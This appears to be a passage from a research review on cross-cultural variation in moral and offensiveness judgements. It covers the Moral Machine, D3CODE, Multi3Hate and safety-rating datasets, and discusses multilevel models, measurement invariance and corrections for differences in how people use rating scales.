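*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and Kim, 2018) is by far the largest of these studies by number of judgements, with 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. In each scene, visitors to a website chose which of two sides to spare. The sides differed in several ways at once, such as the number, age and species of the characters, so the study used conjoint analysis to separate the effects of these attributes. Because the website combined the attributes at random, one can take every scene in which the two sides differed in age and compare how often visitors spared each side, while the other attributes average out. If visitors spared the younger side in 70% of those scenes and the older side in 30%, the preference for youth would be 40 percentage points.

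The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, many lives over few, and the young over the old. Awad told MIT News that people everywhere shared these preferences to some degree, but that their strength varied. A clustering algorithm sorted countries by their preferences into a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. People in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries, favoured the young less strongly. They still favoured them overall, so a car that followed the majority on age alone would spare the younger side there too.

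We can't infer much about the size of the differences from the three clusters, because a clustering algorithm can divide any set of countries into groups, however alike they are. *The Moral Machine experiment* also reports that the differences correlate with countries' institutions and cultural traits, which is better evidence that they aren't noise. However, the kind of people who visited the website may also vary with those institutions and traits. They were volunteers who could afford internet access, as Inside Science pointed out, and they weren't sampled to represent their countries. Such visitors are probably less typical of a poor country than of a rich one, and collecting 40 million decisions doesn't correct for that.

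A smaller body of evidence on moral dilemmas shows a similar pattern. *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) combined 57 samples from 23 countries in which people judged whether it is acceptable to harm one person for the greater good. People generally accepted the harm more readily when it didn't require physical force against the victim. This difference was smaller in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviation.

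Most judgements people make about each other concern more ordinary behaviour. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) presents the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the 90-society survey that Eriksson and colleagues used as their reference. Its scenarios combine behaviours such as flirting, cursing and eating with situations such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. Each participant rated the appropriateness of a random subset of scenarios on a six-point scale, so each scenario received an average of a little over 60 ratings per society.

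The research team also asked participants to choose between moral concerns, for example between causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that affects others badly in a particular situation. They might be more relaxed about cursing in a park, for example, but stricter about talking in a cinema. A single scale from strict to lenient would therefore misplace some societies on some norms.

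The participants were young (27 on average), and at least 55% were students. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than the general populations do, which would make the survey understate the differences. Some sites paid participants, some gave course credit and some used survey companies, which could make the survey overstate the differences. Only 61% of participants passed the attention check, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies, so the team repeated its analysis with only those who passed.

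The survey also shows that a reference can become outdated. In the 26 societies with comparable ratings from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall, but the most vulgar and most inconsiderate behaviours had become less acceptable. The team had predicted this change for inconsiderate behaviour but had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable.

### Offensive comments and hateful memes

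Platforms pay people to label material more contentious than eating on a bus, such as offensive comments. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of how offensive comments were, and Prabhakaran and colleagues used these ratings to calculate their group association indices. The 21 countries were grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each comment. All the raters reported a high level of English. Half of the comments were likely to divide people, judging by earlier ratings, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

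In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues found that average offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab region. The averages differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. But the widest gap is only about three tenths of the standard deviation of ratings within a region, so ratings from even the strictest and most lenient regions overlap heavily.

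The regional averages also hide differences between neighbouring countries. Raters in China averaged below 0.6, so those in the other three Sinosphere countries must have averaged about 0.9 or more. That gap is roughly three quarters of the largest gap between regions. Culture may not fully explain it, because two thirds of the Chinese raters were aged 30 to 50, compared with at most half in any other country. With only 21 countries, one unusual group of raters can change a general conclusion. Davani and colleagues tested whether raters in countries culturally closer to the United States found the comments less offensive. The relationship was significant without China (p = 0.005) but not with it (p = 0.18).

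D3CODE leaves out everyone who doesn't read English well. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) had people judge memes in their own languages. They translated the English captions of 300 memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They hired 445 native speakers from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China who had spent most of their lives in their country and identified with its culture alone. At least five people from each country decided whether each meme was hate speech, and the majority judgement became that country's label.

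Pairs of countries agreed on 74% of the memes on average, a deviation rate of 26%. Bui and colleagues used the same kind of chance baseline as Lee and colleagues did for CREHate, and found that random groups of five agreed on 79%, a deviation rate of 21%. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and were one of three pairs whose agreement was not significantly below that of the random groups. The United States and India agreed least often (67%), 12 points below the random groups. All five countries agreed on 44% of the memes.

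The 5-point gap between countries and random groups is wider than the 2-point gap in CREHate. Judging in one's own language may bring out differences that don't appear in panels of English speakers. But the two studies also used different countries and material, so comparing them can't show whether language explains the wider gap.

American majorities called 51% of the memes hateful and Indian majorities 60%, so Indian raters were somewhat stricter. But strictness explains only part of the disagreement. If the two majorities disagreed on 33% of the memes, the 9-point gap means that only the Indian majority saw hate speech in about 21% of them, and only the American majority did in about 12%. Making every Indian rater a little more lenient would reduce the 21% but probably increase the 12%.

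Agreement also depended on the topic. Pairs of countries agreed on 78% of the memes about religion but only 61% of those about transgender people. The United States and China agreed on 42% of the memes about transgender people, but this figure is imprecise because the 300 memes cover 15 topics, an average of 20 per topic.

Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both countries to explain why Americans and Indians disagreed about memes. About 85% of the explanations were cultural, such as sensitivity about minorities, social norms, history, and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10% were about ambiguity and 5% about language errors. The 85% probably overstates the role of culture, because someone asked to explain why two countries differ over a meme can usually think of a cultural reason, even when a different five raters would have reversed the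 label. Random groups disagreed on 21% of the memes and these two countries on 33%, so a good part of their disagreement could have come from having only five or so raters on each side.

### Separating culture from raters and items

Suppose a platform's raters in India are mostly young men and its raters in Britain are mostly middle-aged women. A difference between the two panels could then reflect age or gender, or a few unusually severe people. A multilevel model estimates these influences together:

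rating = intercept + culture + demographics + rater effect + item effect + error

The intercept is the average rating in a baseline group. The culture and demographic terms are fixed amounts that the model adds for everyone in a category, such as all raters from Latin America or all women. The rater effect is how much stricter or more lenient one person is than others in the same categories. The item effect is how much worse than average people find one item. The error is whatever remains, including a rater's particular reaction to a particular item.

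Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted such models to D3CODE and seven other datasets. They represented culture by cultural zone, a set of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey. In a version without demographics, the average D3CODE rater in an English-speaking country gave 0.89. Living in the African-Islamic zone added 0.30 and living in the Confucian zone subtracted 0.19. The standard deviation was about 0.64 for rater effects, 0.47 for item effects within a topic and 1.05 for the error. If an Egyptian rater who is one standard deviation stricter than her zone's average judges a comment that is one standard deviation milder than usual, on an average topic, the model predicts 0.89 + 0.30 + 0.64 − 0.47 = 1.36. Her own strictness adds 0.64, about twice the 0.30 that her zone adds.

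Including a rater effect also helps prevent false findings. A severe rater in D3CODE can give up to 40 severe ratings, and without rater effects in the model, each would count as independent evidence about her culture.

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether culture explains differences in ratings that demographics do not. They first fitted a model with age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, then added cultural zone and checked whether the fit improved by more than extra terms would achieve by chance. They also measured how much the variance of the rater effects fell, since any fall means that zone accounts for some of what had looked like individual strictness. Their search produced 1,062 candidate records, but only eight datasets recorded both demographics and a geographical background for each rater.

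| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Did zone improve prediction? | Fall in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot replies | 119 | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,309 | Yes | 4.8% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 1,416 | Yes | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | No | 2.1% |
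| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | 1,303 | Yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | Generated images | 636 | No | None (a rise of 0.3%) |

Including zone improved prediction in six of the eight datasets, but reduced rater variance by only 4.6% on average. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is 2.7%. Raters from each culture in that dataset judged a separate set of images, so differences between zones could come from the images rather than the people. PRISM has a similar weakness because each person rated their own conversations. In the four datasets designed to have raters from different countries judge the same items (DICES-990, D3CODE, Severity and CREHate), the reduction ranges from 1.1% to 6.5%.

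These percentages refer to the variance between raters, which is only part of the total variance in ratings. In D3CODE, rater effects make up about 22% of the total, so a 5% fall in rater variance equals about 1% of the total. In CREHate, rater effects make up only about 7% and item effects make up 53%, so raters in its five countries largely agreed about which posts were worse than others.

A factor that explains 1% of the variation can still matter to a platform, because individual differences average out in a large panel and a shared cultural difference doesn't. For a single D3CODE comment, the average of five raters from one zone has a standard deviation of about 0.55 around the zone's true average, nearly twice the 0.30 difference between the African-Islamic and English-speaking zones. With 100 raters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.12, while the difference between the zones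 stays at 0.30.

The model may also understate the role of culture. Its culture term shifts every rating from a zone by the same amount, so it captures differences in how strict zones are but not in what they object to. If raters in one zone condemned blasphemy and tolerated insults to gay people, and raters in another did the reverse, their averages could be equal. The culture term would then be zero, and the disagreement would be counted as error. American and Indian raters in Multi3Hate differed partly in this way. Measuring such differences would require a model in which the effect of culture can vary from item to item.

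The results also depend on how researchers define cultural groups and assign people to them. When Saakyan and colleagues replaced the zones with four broad quadrants of the same cultural map, culture improved prediction beyond demographics in five datasets rather than six, and no longer did so in PRISM. In DIVE, the image study from *Whose View of Safety?*, cultural zone predicted ratings when the researchers assigned it by country of birth (p = 0.003) but not by nationality (p = 0.34). They had other reasons for preferring country of birth, but they also cited its better fit, and choosing a measure partly by fit makes an effect somewhat easier to find.

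Even the effect of birthplace in DIVE disappeared once the model included demographics. The raters all lived in Britain or the United States, and ethnicity and country of birth overlap so much that controlling for demographics may have left little variation to attribute to culture. D3CODE, by contrast, recorded no ethnicity, so "beyond demographics" in that study means only beyond age and gender.

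### Variation within countries

In Davani and colleagues' multilevel model of the D3CODE ratings, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Saakyan and colleagues' model of the same data implies only 22% for individual differences, so such shares depend a good deal on the rest of the model. Culture's share is small in both models, in line with the 1–7% that Taras and colleagues found for country in individual answers about work values.

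Moral values might explain some of the individual differences. After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others). Davani and colleagues split each person's care score into their country's average and their deviation from it. People who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a highly significant effect. The effect of the country's average was not significant (p = 0.087), and Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter far more than geographical culture. However, the estimated effect of the country's average was 0.27, nearly twice as large. The data cover thousands of individuals but only 21 countries, so the country estimate is much less precise, and its lack of significance is weak evidence that national values don't matter.

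People with similar values don't necessarily judge alike. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six clusters by their moral concerns and calculated a group association index for each, which is above 1 when members agree more with each other than with outsiders. One cluster scored 1.46, higher than any region, but another scored only 0.75. Scores for the regions varied less, from 1.00 to 1.36.

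Demographic differences can also change direction from one culture to another. In Saakyan and colleagues' most detailed model of the D3CODE data, women gave ratings 0.26 points higher than men in English-speaking countries but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. A model with a single term for gender averages these opposite effects and may show almost no gender effect. D3CODE was the only one of the eight datasets in which such interactions improved prediction. It was the largest and the only one that balanced gender and age within each zone, so the interactions may have gone undetected in the others.

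A much stricter test found even fewer effects that generalise. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) used multilevel models to test up to 5,264 possible predictors of how people rate harmful language, including characteristics of the raters, features of the text and combinations of the two. The method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero and keeps only the clear ones. In two English datasets, POPQUORN and MHS, it kept no rater characteristic on its own, whether age, gender, race or education. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN found demographic effects, possibly because it had no term for individual raters.

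Some combinations of factors did affect ratings. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. In MHS, age made a bigger difference among people with strong political views, and its effect went in opposite directions for liberals and conservatives. Neither finding held in the other dataset.

These two datasets are not a test of culture, because the characteristics that Maurer and colleagues analysed in them don't include country. For D3CODE, which does record country, they split the raters into two similar halves and modelled each half separately. Only one characteristic, care, remained on its own in both models. This is compatible with the clear effect of cultural zone in the same data, because Saakyan and colleagues tested a handful of zones on all the raters, while Maurer and colleagues tested separate terms for individual countries alongside moral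 values and many other predictors, with only half the raters in each model. Still, their result suggests that a platform shouldn't expect a demographic effect found in one dataset to reappear in the next.

### Items that only one group would call unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues looked for culturally sensitive items, which probably only one cultural group would judge unsafe, because averages over thousands of items can't show which verdicts would change if a group were missing from the panel. They grouped countries into the four quadrants of the cultural map, based on whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they prioritize survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression.

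For each group, the method starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" judgements, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. It then updates on the votes and calculates the probability that more than half of the wider group would say "unsafe". If four of five raters say "unsafe", that probability is 0.89, and if one of five does, it is 0.11. The sensitivity score is the probability that a majority of the first group would say "unsafe" and that no other group's majority would:

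score = 0.89 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.79

For each additional group, one multiplies by another factor of this kind. An item counts as culturally sensitive if the score exceeds 0.5 for one group.

| "Unsafe" votes in the first group | "Unsafe" votes in the second group | Majority probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.66 and 0.34 | 0.43 |
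| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.69 and 0.06 | 0.64 |

The method in the last row can select an item on little evidence. It requires only three raters per group, and a two-to-one vote in one group qualifies if the other group is unanimous. Some of the items it finds are easy to understand. For example, one D3CODE comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that other items have no obvious cultural explanation.

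On average across six datasets, 10.5% of items were culturally sensitive. The rate ranged from 3.0% in Severity to 13.9% in DIVE. The figure for NLPositionality comes from one item out of nine. The average falls to 3.4% when the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.7, and to 0.4% when it is raised to 0.9.

The roughly 10% of items that would go undetected is a share of all valid items, meaning those with enough votes from at least two quadrants, although Saakyan and colleagues at one point describe it as a share of *unsafe* items. This figure adds up the items that only one quadrant would flag, across all four quadrants, so a panel that left out just one quadrant would miss fewer. In D3CODE, a panel without the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 of the 485 sensitive items, or 6.5% of all valid items, while one without the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 12.

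The loss can be much larger as a share of the items that the missing group considers unsafe. In DICES-990, an Indian majority would probably have called 223 of the 990 chatbot replies unsafe. Of these, 107 were culturally sensitive, so an American panel would probably have passed them. That is 11% of all replies but 48% of those that the Indian raters objected to. An Indian panel would have passed 23 (18%) of the 127 replies that an American majority would probably have called unsafe.

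Saakyan and colleagues report no chance baseline for these rates, and it could be high. Suppose two groups of five come from the same population, half of which would call an item unsafe. One of the groups will exceed the 0.5 threshold 30% of the time, even though there is no cultural difference. If 70% of the population would call the item unsafe, the figure is 19%, and if 90% would, it is 1.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the first two figures to 7% and 3%. A dataset full of contentious items, such as D3CODE, could therefore reach a rate of 10% largely by chance.

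The evidence from DICES-990 is probably firmer, because each reply has about 50 ratings across the two countries and the ratings for most replies are not close to evenly split. DICES-990 also has the highest rate of any dataset at the 0.7 threshold, 7.5%. To estimate how much of any of these rates is due to culture, one could shuffle the cultural labels among the raters, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with demographic profiles, and count how many items still qualify.

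## How much of a measured difference comes from the questions and the rating scale?

Shuffling the cultural labels can show that a gap between groups is too large to be chance, but not whether the groups have different values or just use the rating scale differently. Saakyan and colleagues' model of the D3CODE ratings separates the effect of a cultural zone from the strictness of individual raters. It can't separate values shared by most raters in a zone from answering habits they share, because both would shift the ratings in the same way.

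How much of a measured difference comes from the questions and rating scale depends on the questionnaire. In the World Values Survey, correcting for their effects leaves countries in roughly the same order on attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality. On some other questionnaires, corrections reverse the order of countries or remove most of the difference between them, and it is often unclear whether the corrected figures are any better.

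### Why people with the same values give different ratings

Response styles are habits of answering that don't depend on what the question is about. Extreme responders favour the ends of a scale. If two people feel the same about three comments, one may rate them 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the other 0, 2 and 4. Their averages are equal, but a platform that removes anything rated 4 would remove a comment only if it used the second person's ratings. Other people favour the midpoint. All the regional averages in D3CODE are well below the midpoint, so a region where people prefer the middle of the scale would look stricter than it is. A region of extreme responders would probably look more lenient than it is, since most of their ratings would move towards 0.

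People may also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Researchers can counter this by reversing some statements, so that agreement raises the score on some and lowers it on others. The General System Justification scale, which measures how fair people think their society is, has eight statements, two of them reversed. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) compares 30 countries' scores on it with independent ratings of how well each country is governed. The correlation was 0.60 with all eight statements and 0.55 without the reversed ones. One reversed statement, that society needs radical restructuring, had a correlation of 0.72 on its own. We would expect these results if a habit of agreeing distorts answers to the other statements, but with only 30 countries, the difference between 0.55 and 0.60 is weak evidence.

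Measurement can also hide a real difference. People tend to describe themselves by comparison with those around them, so a Japanese woman who says she is only moderately attached to her group may mean moderately for Japan. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) called this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires didn't show it. When the researchers manipulated which group people compared themselves with, the expected difference grew. Ratings of offensive comments could similarly hide a difference if raters judge the comments against what they usually hear.

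Translation and the way a survey is run can each shift the answers, and it is hard to tell afterwards which did. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* surveyed health professionals in California, urban France and urban China, and found that the questions worked differently in each country. It lists three possible causes: respondents may have understood the wording differently, the survey was entirely online in California but partly on paper elsewhere, and the pressure to give a respectable answer may have varied.

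Asking everyone in English avoids translation but makes many people judge in a second language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. More people said yes when they read the dilemma in a foreign language than in their own. When flipping a switch was enough to save the five, the language made almost no difference. One explanation is that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. If it also dulls the reaction to insults, D3CODE regions whose raters read the comments in a second language will look more tolerant than they are.

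Some questions leave more room for interpretation than others, for instance about whether raters should give their own view or their community's. In *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), 24 people labelled comments in two groups. One group applied the definition of hate speech in Maltese law and answered yes or no. The other answered narrower questions, such as whether a comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority and whether it contained a threat, and the researchers derived a yes or no from the answers. Agreement, measured by a chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. The study didn't compare cultures, but narrower questions might reduce disagreement between them too. However, the researchers, not the raters, then decide which combinations of features amount to hate.

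### Three levels of measurement invariance

When several questions measure one value, psychologists can test whether they work the same way in different cultures. The usual model is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the person's value rises by one point. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose value is zero. Measurement invariance means that the model is the same in every culture. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) distinguishes three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one above it in the table.

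| Level | What is the same in every culture | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | The structure of the value, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings | Differences within cultures, such as the gap between young and old |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose the average value is 3 in two countries and the loading is 1 in both, but the intercept is 0 in one and −0.5 in the other, perhaps because "justifiable" became a stronger word in translation. The average answers are 3 and 2.5, although the average values are identical. A comparison of young and old people within each country would still be correct. If the loading in the second country were 0.5, that comparison would also fail, because a two-point gap between young and old there would look like a one-point gap.

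The standard test, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, fits the model to all the countries at once, then constrains the loadings, and after them the intercepts, to be equal across countries. If the fit becomes much worse at either step, that level of invariance does not hold.

Passing the test doesn't rule out a response style. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, all their intercepts rise together, which looks the same in the model as a higher average on the value being measured. The test detects only distortions that affect some questions more than others. It also needs several questions about the same value, so it can't be applied to a gap in the ratings of a single comment.

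### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Psychologists have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in dozens of cultures to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in 27 countries that the 20-question short form failed at the lowest level. In each of the first nine countries, the model produced at least one impossible correlation, above 1, between two foundations that are supposed to be separate. This usually means that a questionnaire measures fewer things than its designers intended.

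*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached a more favourable result with data from 30 societies, finding the five foundations both in WEIRD samples (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and in the others. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can fit two large pooled samples without fitting each country in them. Even between the two pooled samples the loadings differed, so comparing average scores would not be justified.

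Measured differences may come partly from the questions rather than from culture. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) gave 1,496 students a Dutch translation of the questionnaire's short form. The answers didn't fit the five-foundation model, and the questionnaire failed to reach metric invariance even between men and women.

Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution). They tested it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. It is unrealistic to expect loadings and intercepts to be exactly equal across so many countries, so they used a method called alignment. Alignment starts with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then searches for country averages that leave most of these parameters nearly equal and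 a few very different, instead of many moderately different. By convention, researchers may compare the averages if no more than 25% of the parameters differ.

Five of the six foundations met this standard, with the share of differing intercepts ranging from 5.3% for care to 24.6% for loyalty, which only just passed. Purity failed, at 39.5%. Atari and colleagues attribute this mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their figures, these two countries account for at most 10 of about 45 differing intercepts. Purity would still fail without the two countries, at about 34%.

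Purity is also the foundation on which countries appear to differ most. Its correlation with cultural distance from the United States was 0.43, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other five foundations. The largest cultural difference in the study is therefore on the foundation with the weakest evidence that the questions measure the same thing everywhere.

On all six foundations, people scored higher the further their country was from the United States. People in more distant countries may care more about everything from equality to chastity, or they may agree more readily with statements. The questionnaire can't separate these explanations because all 36 statements in the MFQ-2 are worded so that agreement raises the score. Alignment doesn't help, because agreeing more readily shifts all the intercepts together.

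### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The cultural map that Saakyan and colleagues used is based on two dimensions of the World Values Survey, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that people's answers form either dimension. Two newer indices, of secular and emancipative values, which the political scientist Christian Welzel proposed in 2013, did somewhat better in their tests. But they found the survey's value scores comparable only among a few advanced post-industrial democracies.

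Their test of emancipative values covered four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with only one country in each of three zones. Sokolov extended it to all ten. The index combines twelve questions in four groups: autonomy (which qualities children should have), choice (whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified), gender equality, and voice (whether free speech and popular influence are priorities). In every zone, at least one question was only weakly related to its group or related in the wrong direction, so the index failed even configural invariance.

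Choice was the exception and failed the exact test badly. A fit index on which 1 is perfect fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when Sokolov required the loadings to be equal across groups, and to 0.557 when he required equal intercepts too. He then used a Bayesian method that lets both vary slightly between groups. By that standard, choice was comparable across all ten zones and, with some exceptions, across countries.

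Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who started this line of research, rejected such tests in 2016. They argued that their indices are formative, meaning that the components define the index rather than reflect a single trait that causes a person's answers. The prices of bread and rent define a cost-of-living index in the same way, whether or not they rise together. In their view, culture exists mainly at the level of societies, so weak correlations between individuals' answers to different questions don't matter if the country averages fit together.

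A later paper by Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, adds a mathematical objection. When a country's average is close to the end of a scale, answers there have little room to vary. On a scale from 1 to 10, the largest possible standard deviation is 4.5 if the average is 5.5, but only 2.1 if the average is 1.5. Answers that barely vary can't correlate strongly, so the model fits badly in countries where nearly everyone agrees, even if people there understand the questions perfectly. Welzel and colleagues would rather judge an index by whether it correlates with what theory predicts.

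Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for calling the indices formative and overlook models designed for answers in ordered categories. They also point out that correlating national averages with other variables assumes that the averages are comparable. For example, if people in poorer countries agree more readily with statements, any score that agreement inflates will correlate with poverty. Sokolov's simulations show that a bias shared by people in the same country can strengthen correlations between national averages. *Against the Mainstream*, a reply by Welzel's group, repeats that failed invariance is a by-product of averages that lie far apart on a scale with fixed endpoints.

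The evidence doesn't fully support either side. Sokolov did use a method for ordered categories, and the index still failed the test, even on its ordinary agree-or-disagree questions about gender. But *The Mismeasure of Culture* used the same kind of method on the system justification scale, and the fit was poor in the six countries with the least varied answers, including Serbia and Lebanon, where most people rejected the statements. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for the cause of a gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap is false.

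This dispute only partly affects Saakyan and colleagues' main finding, because a grouping of countries can predict offensiveness ratings even if the map's dimensions aren't coherent values. But it does weaken any claim that raters from two quadrants disagree about a comment *because* those from one value self-expression more.

### Standardising each person's ratings

The simplest correction subtracts a person's average rating from each of their ratings and divides by the spread of their ratings:

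standardised rating = (rating − person's average) ÷ person's standard deviation

Standardizing each person's ratings by their own average and spread makes the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 4 identical. This method assumes that everyone would have the same average and spread if they all used the scale the same way.

Atari and colleagues' averages show how much the first step alone can change. Of the 19 countries, Egypt scored highest on care and four other foundations, and Japan scored lowest on care and four others.

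| Country | Care | Average of all six foundations | Care minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.18 | +0.20 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.73 | +0.30 |

The subtraction moves Japan from 19th place to 12th and Egypt from first to a tie for 17th. If Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale and Egyptians favour it, the new order is closer to the truth. But if Egyptians feel more strongly about all six foundations, the subtraction has removed that difference and left only the order of priorities within each country. It would also remove any finding that one society is more permissive overall than another.

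Situational judgement tests, which employers use to select staff, provide evidence that standardising can remove error. Applicants read about a problem at work and rate how effective different responses would be, and their score depends on how close their ratings are to experts' ratings. Suppose the experts rate three responses 2, 3 and 4. An applicant who rates them 1, 3 and 5 has put the responses in the right order with the right relative spacing, but loses marks for using the ends of the scale.

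In *Toward an Understanding of Situational Judgment Item Validity and Group Differences*, McDaniel, Psotka and colleagues (2011) corrected for the level and spread of each applicant's ratings. The gap between the average scores of White and Black Americans shrank substantially, because the two groups differed on average in how often they chose extreme ratings. The test questions also became more valid, which matters more because a correction that removed real differences in judgement should have made them less valid.

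Value judgements rarely come with an outside check such as job performance, so it is hard to tell whether someone who rates every slur 4 is an extreme responder or is deeply offended by slurs. Standardising is safest when the goal is only to find out which items each group finds worst. A platform that has to decide how many comments to remove also needs the overall level of the ratings, which standardising discards.

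### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers use anchoring vignettes to try to remove differences in how people use a rating scale while keeping differences in the level of their judgements. For example, everyone who rates a comment's offensiveness from 0 to 10 also rates the same three reference comments, and the researcher records where each person places the comment among them.

| What they rate | Ana | Ben |
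|---|---|---|
| Reference 1: a mild joke | 4 | 1 |
| Reference 2: an insult | 7 | 3 |
| Reference 3: a threat | 9 | 6 |
| The comment of interest | 6 | 4 |

Ana's raw rating of the comment is 6 and Ben's is 4. But Ana places the comment between the joke and the insult, while Ben places it between the insult and the threat. Three references give seven possible positions, counting ties, from 1 (below the joke) to 7 (above the threat). On this scale, Ana's rating becomes 3 and Ben's becomes 5, so Ben now rates the comment as more offensive than Ana does.

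King, Murray and colleagues (2004) found a similar reversal between countries in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. Both groups also rated fictional people with varying degrees of political influence. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the fictional people, Mexicans had more say than Chinese respondents, which is more plausible because Mexico had competitive elections.

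The method assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the references and the item, and that everyone sees the references the same way. The second assumption is reasonable for a story about a man who can't vote, but much harder to defend for value judgements, because the references are then value judgements too. If Ben gave the insult a 3 because insults really bother him less, his adjusted score exaggerates how offensive he finds the comment. And if Ana is more offended than Ben by all four comments, the adjustment hides that difference. References that the cultures agree on would solve this, but finding them requires ratings that are already comparable.

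### Forced choice

In a forced choice, people pick or rank options instead of rating each one. The Moral Machine, for example, asked people which of two sides to spare. People can't agree with both sides or choose a midpoint, so no statistical correction is needed for those habits. The method still assumes that the options mean the same thing everywhere.

Autonomy and voice, two parts of the emancipative values index that rely on such choices, were among its most problematic. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* says this may be partly because ordinary factor analysis isn't suited to rankings. But it also cites a study by Ippel, Gelissen and Moors that applied a suitable method to the four priorities behind the voice questions and still found no invariance across ten Western European countries. Ranking doesn't ensure that people understand the options in the same way, even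 if it may remove some response styles.

A ranking also doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences. A person who slightly prefers free speech to public order gives the same answer as one who would go to prison for free speech. If most members of a minority feel strongly about an issue and most of the majority hardly care, a forced choice makes the two groups look equally committed.

### Allowing small differences between countries

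Alignment and Sokolov's Bayesian method correct the model instead of the ratings. Both assume that most questions work in nearly the same way in most countries, so that a few exceptions can be estimated and allowed for. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* reports a favourable case. The scale, which measures belief in good and evil as real forces, failed the test of exact invariance, but its averages became comparable once the researchers let one question's intercept vary between groups.

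For the choice measure, Sokolov compared corrected and raw national averages in four survey waves. They correlated at between 0.905 and 0.935 in three waves and at 0.817 in the fourth, so the raw scores would have ranked countries fairly accurately. However, Sokolov notes that raw scores may overestimate acceptance in countries with low or high scores and underestimate it in those with medium scores.

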